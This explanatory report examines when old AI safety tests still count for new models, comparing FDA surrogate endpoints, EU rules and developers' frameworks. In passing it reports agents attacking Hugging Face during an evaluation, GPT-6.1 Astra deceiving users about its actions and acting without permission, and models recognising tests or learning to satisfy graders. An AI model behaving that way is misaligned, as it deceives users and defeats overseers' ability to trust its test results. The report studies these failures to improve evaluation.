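Developers and regulators can't re-validate every test for every release, so they need a rule for deciding when old evidence still counts. They could require new evidence for every new kind of system, trust the rankings that old tests give, or release the system in stages and check forecasts along the way. A sensible rule draws on all three and requires the most evidence when the system has changed in a way known to invalidate tests and a mistake would be hard to undo.

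### Fresh evidence for every new kind of system

Drug regulators come closest to requiring re-validation. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA warns companies not to assume that a surrogate endpoint suitable for one drug programme will suit another in a different clinical setting. It also says that researchers sometimes need to re-evaluate a surrogate clinically as scientific understanding changes.

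Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim about an AI system needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures, and that validation is never finished. By that standard, a slightly improved chatbot needs little new evidence, but an agent that runs for days on its own needs a lot.

Full-scale evidence can arrive too late to be useful. The second asphalt trial took ten years from construction to final report. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a validation study lasting a year would describe models that few people still used.

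A company that waits for evidence may also fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this promise in February 2026. The argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead.

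Tests are hardest to re-validate when the outcome they predict is itself harmful. Nobody should release a model to find out whether it will help someone make a weapon. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

When a system is already in wide use, a controlled full-scale trial can still be less dangerous than going without one. Patients died as a result of the trial of drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, but doctors were already prescribing those drugs. Without the trial, more patients would probably have died before anyone noticed the danger.

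### Trusting the ranking

Salaudeen and colleagues also defend old benchmarks, arguing that a new optimiser, architecture or training procedure that improves scores on several benchmarks tends to improve performance on a real-world task too. The ImageNet results fit this pattern. For someone choosing a chatbot, a ranking that is usually right may be enough, because switching after a bad choice is easy.

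OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* argues that results on everyday tasks can't support such a general claim, and that OpenAI should say only that Astra did better on the tests.

Even a correct ranking may not show whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks. It would cause 2.5 times as many incidents, and each incident may be more serious if the new model is more capable.

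### Releasing in stages

OpenAI now defends a staged approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026): research in isolated environments, then use by its own staff, then release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Each stage can therefore test a forecast made at the previous one, while fewer people are exposed to a mistake.

A limited release suits what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A limited release produces some evidence before conclusive data are available.

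Success at one stage is imperfect evidence about the next because the conditions change. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, but good behavior during that training doesn't show how a model will behave with internet access. A model that behaves well with OpenAI's engineers may also behave differently with customers. Early stages can also fail to contain harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during research, and it led OpenAI to conclude that isolation alone isn't enough.

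Staging also has drawbacks. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the monitored models. Staging also works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is possible when it runs on the company's own servers but not once the public has downloaded its parameters.

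### Signs that an old validation may no longer apply

The ways in which tests fail suggest four practical triggers for re-validation.

| Change in the system | Why the old evidence may not apply | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism, training method or kind of training data | It may affect the outcome in a way the test misses | Compare old and new systems that have the same test score |
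| Score outside the validated range | The relation between score and outcome may change there | Build a weaker version of the new system that scores within the range |
| New tools, permissions or users | The system will meet situations that the test leaves out | Repeat the test in a simulation that includes them |
| Training or selection against the test | The system may have learned to pass without improving | Use a new test that the developers kept out of training |

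The first trigger includes training data because CLIP's unusual robustness seems to have come mainly from its varied images.

Disagreement between tests is another warning sign. If two tests ranked all the earlier models alike but disagree about the new one, at least one of them probably no longer predicts full-scale performance as well as it did. Developers can check for this with results they already have. Agreement is weaker evidence that the tests still work, since both can miss the same problem.

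Almost every leading AI model meets at least one of these triggers, so the triggers are more useful for deciding how much to check than whether to check. A model that scores slightly higher and was trained with a familiar method might need a few days of extra testing. A model trained with a new method and given access to the internet needs much more.

### Cheaper ways to re-validate

Drug regulators often accept a bridging study, a small study that tests whether existing evidence applies to a new population or setting. FDA's table contains a similar rule for osteoporosis. A company must first show that its drug prevents spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. It can then use bone density, which is quicker to measure, to show that the drug works in men.

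FDA uses related reasoning when a full trial is impractical. For a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, a company can rely on antibody levels if a trial has shown that they predict protection, for example a trial of a seasonal flu vaccine made with the same technology. For anthrax, which researchers can't ethically expose people to, FDA lists antibodies under the "Animal Rule", which lets it use animal studies as evidence that a product works.

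In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Small runs are a reasonable guide to a large run if the behaviour being tested already appears in small models. They would miss behaviour that emerges only at full scale, much as results from small training runs can lead developers to choose the wrong optimiser for a large one.

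If a few full-scale trials are affordable, the choice of systems matters a great deal. Suppose engineers can run four trials to learn how performance changes with a proxy score. The error in the slope they estimate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

where *S*i is the score of each system and *S̄* is the average. Four systems that score 4, 5, 5 and 6 give a sum of 2, while four that score 2, 2, 8 and 8 give a sum of 36. The second set therefore estimates the slope with less than a quarter of the error, for the same number of trials. Engineers would still need at least one system in the middle to see whether the relation is a straight line. If they want to choose between two proxies, they should pick systems that the proxies rank in opposite orders.

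Forecasts are more useful if a developer freezes them before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. A company should record the predicted rates, the grader, the scoring rule and the result that would make it withdraw the model. It should also record what it would predict if nothing had changed, because a forecast adds little if it is no more accurate than that baseline. An outside body could hold the record so that nobody can revise it after seeing the results.

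Field testing covers some of what a laboratory leaves out. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which tests each application in three ways. Evaluators check whether it does what its developers claim, red-teamers try to make it fail, and ordinary people use it under realistic conditions. Comparing the results shows whether problems found in the laboratory also appear in use. The tasks in ARIA's pilot included planning meals and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. These tasks are safe to test on volunteers, but they can reveal little about rare or catastrophic failures.

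### A new model given its predecessor's tests

Suppose a company trains a coding agent with a new reinforcement-learning method and gives it the safety test it used for earlier agents. The test measures how often an agent takes actions the user didn't authorise. Earlier agents did so in 1.5% to 4% of test cases, and about half as often in real use. The predecessor's rates were 2% in the test and 1% in use. The new agent's test rate is 0.5%, so its rate in use should be 0.25% if the old ratio holds.

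This agent sets off all four triggers. Its training method is new, its score is outside the old range, and it can start other agents, which its predecessor couldn't do. The company also trained it with an automated grader similar to the one that scores the test. The low rate could mean that the agent is much safer, or that it has learned what the grader checks for.

The company could run a bridging study in which its staff use the agent for 2,000 low-risk tasks, with the predecessor's permissions and a person checking every action. Before starting, it would commit to two forecasts: about 5 unauthorised actions if the old relation between test results and performance in use still holds, and about 20 if the agent is no safer in use than its predecessor.

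The study is large enough to distinguish a true average of 5 from one of 20. If the true average were 5, a result of 16 or more would occur about once in 14,000 studies. If it were 20, a result of 5 or fewer would be about equally rare. If the staff find 16, the estimated rate is 0.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. Most of the improvement seen in the test would then have disappeared, and the agent may be no safer than the one it replaces.

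A result of 5 would support the old relation, but only for similar tasks with the old permissions. The company would still have to test the agent's ability to start other agents, first in a simulation and then with a few users. It would also have to run a test with a different grader and check whether the new agent recognises tests more often than the old one did.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed where its predecessor had done better. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, for example about which actions it had taken. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it.

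The company didn't need a perfectly validated test to justify the delay. If the tests were wrong, it lost some time and revenue, whereas ignoring correct tests would have given its customers a less honest agent. A bad result can therefore justify a delay even when a good result from the same test wouldn't justify a release.

OpenAI hopes to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If developers use the failed tests to guide that training, passing the same tests will be weaker evidence than passing new ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it repeated attacks from earlier testing periods to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned, and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

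### How many clean results rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a sample of 1 million conversations has an expected 0.1 failures, so it will show none about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* conversations without a failure, because at a rate of *p* the chance of seeing no failures in that many is about 5%.

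| Failure rate | Chance that 1 million conversations show none | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 299 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million |

The last figure is more than 20 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's whole deployment simulation study. Yet a service with 1 billion conversations a month would have about 100 of these failures in that time.

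The tester may need even more conversations. If the grader misses half of all failures, the number rises to 60 million. If the grader also raises a false alarm once in 100,000 conversations, people will have to check about 600 false alarms. Similar conversations also provide less evidence than independent ones.

A modest test can provide strong evidence about common problems. Kaur points out that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is easily large enough to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. A clean result provides almost no evidence about rare problems, though a single failure provides a lot. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. After a clean run of 520 prompts, the odds that a tester has the worse model fall by about 0.3%, but one failure in those prompts nearly doubles the odds.

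Thirty million conversations without a failure in an old model are evidence about a new kind of model only if the two fail for the same reasons. A developer that changes its training method every few months may never collect enough conversations with one model before replacing it.

Testing where failures are likely can greatly reduce the number of test conversations needed. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but only in the 1 in 10,000 that involve a certain kind of request. Within that group the rate is 1 in 1,000, so about 3,000 conversations without a failure are enough. But developers usually learn where failures occur from older models, and a new model may fail elsewhere.

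Skilled red-teaming can be even more efficient. Kaur considers a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that one such campaign, if it fails, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harm. But nobody has measured such success rates for a new kind of model.

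### How FDA decides which surrogates to accept

Each row of FDA's table lists a disease, a group of patients, a surrogate and a drug mechanism. The standard the agency applies depends on what it knows about the surrogate.

A surrogate that is known to predict a benefit to patients can support traditional approval. Blood pressure has this status for hypertension, and the FDA lists it as "mechanism agnostic" because many mechanisms are associated with it. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, and later trials check whether the benefit is real. A reduction in amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease, has this weaker status, and the only mechanism listed for it is a type of antibody.

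FDA updates its table of surrogate endpoints every six months. The table leaves out a surrogate that supported an accelerated approval if later trials failed to show the expected benefit. Few AI developers have an equivalent rule for dropping tests that fail to predict behaviour in use.

Assessing a new drug still takes judgement, even with the table. For LDL cholesterol in adults, FDA gives the mechanism only as "lipid-lowering". That describes a drug's effect on the surrogate and would also fit torcetrapib, which lowered LDL and increased deaths. FDA therefore decides case by case whether a surrogate is acceptable, and says the table can't replace discussions with its reviewers. Wallach, a researcher quoted by MDedge, calls the table a great first step but says it lacks a key column, the evidence for each surrogate. Without it, an outsider can't judge how far the evidence extends to a new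 mechanism.

### The European rule for similar models

Under the European Union's AI Act, the validity of benchmarks is a legal question as well as a scientific one. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings many more obligations. If the benchmarks don't track risk, the classification may become meaningless.

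The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. It allows them to skip independent outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. Three conditions apply:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm.
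- The new model scores no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

These conditions suit a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship will usually fail the second condition because it scores higher on capability benchmarks. The conditions are weakest for a model that is trained in a new way but scores no higher than the old one, because the third condition covers only known differences, and the risk with a new kind of system is a difference nobody has found yet.

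Under the Code, developers should also update their risk assessment when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. Examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests (whether their results apply outside the test). This last example is the closest the Code comes to requiring re-validation, but developers have to notice the problem themselves.

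OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices align with the Code and with California's frontier AI law. OpenAI says the framework covers its released models and, for the risk that a model will evade oversight, some models it uses only internally.

### Developers' own rules

Early rules tied testing to the amount of computation used in training. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, OpenAI's first framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase.

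*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that Anthropic's wider interval between tests could be unsafe. One ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less. A change over a threefold increase could begin and end between two of Anthropic's tests, but at least one of OpenAI's would fall within it. But more frequent testing helps only if the test can detect the change.

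Later frameworks concentrated on capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. These rules govern when to run a test, which is a separate question from when to check that the test still works.

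OpenAI's September 2026 proposals, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, come closer to that second question. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, it says, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

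Several of OpenAI's guidelines address ways a safety test can fail. The headings listed by thezvi include worst-case stress tests and backtesting, which normally means checking a method against known results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, so a 30% threshold would have stopped OpenAI from relying on those tests. Automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.

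These guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, so a developer could follow them all and still release the model under untested conditions. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November partly address this problem because they cover the move to internal and then public use.

In the same month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine partly trained models and training data, in part to check whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers. Outsiders who can see only test scores can't check this. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it gives the assessors less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

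OpenAI has since suggested a common measure for deciding when a model needs new safeguards. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

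$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

where *L* is the model's average loss per token. A lower value means better predictions.

Perplexity is itself a laboratory proxy, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it can't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A new reinforcement-learning method could therefore make a model much more capable without moving it across a perplexity threshold, so other evaluations would have to detect the change. Pachocki also says that values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.
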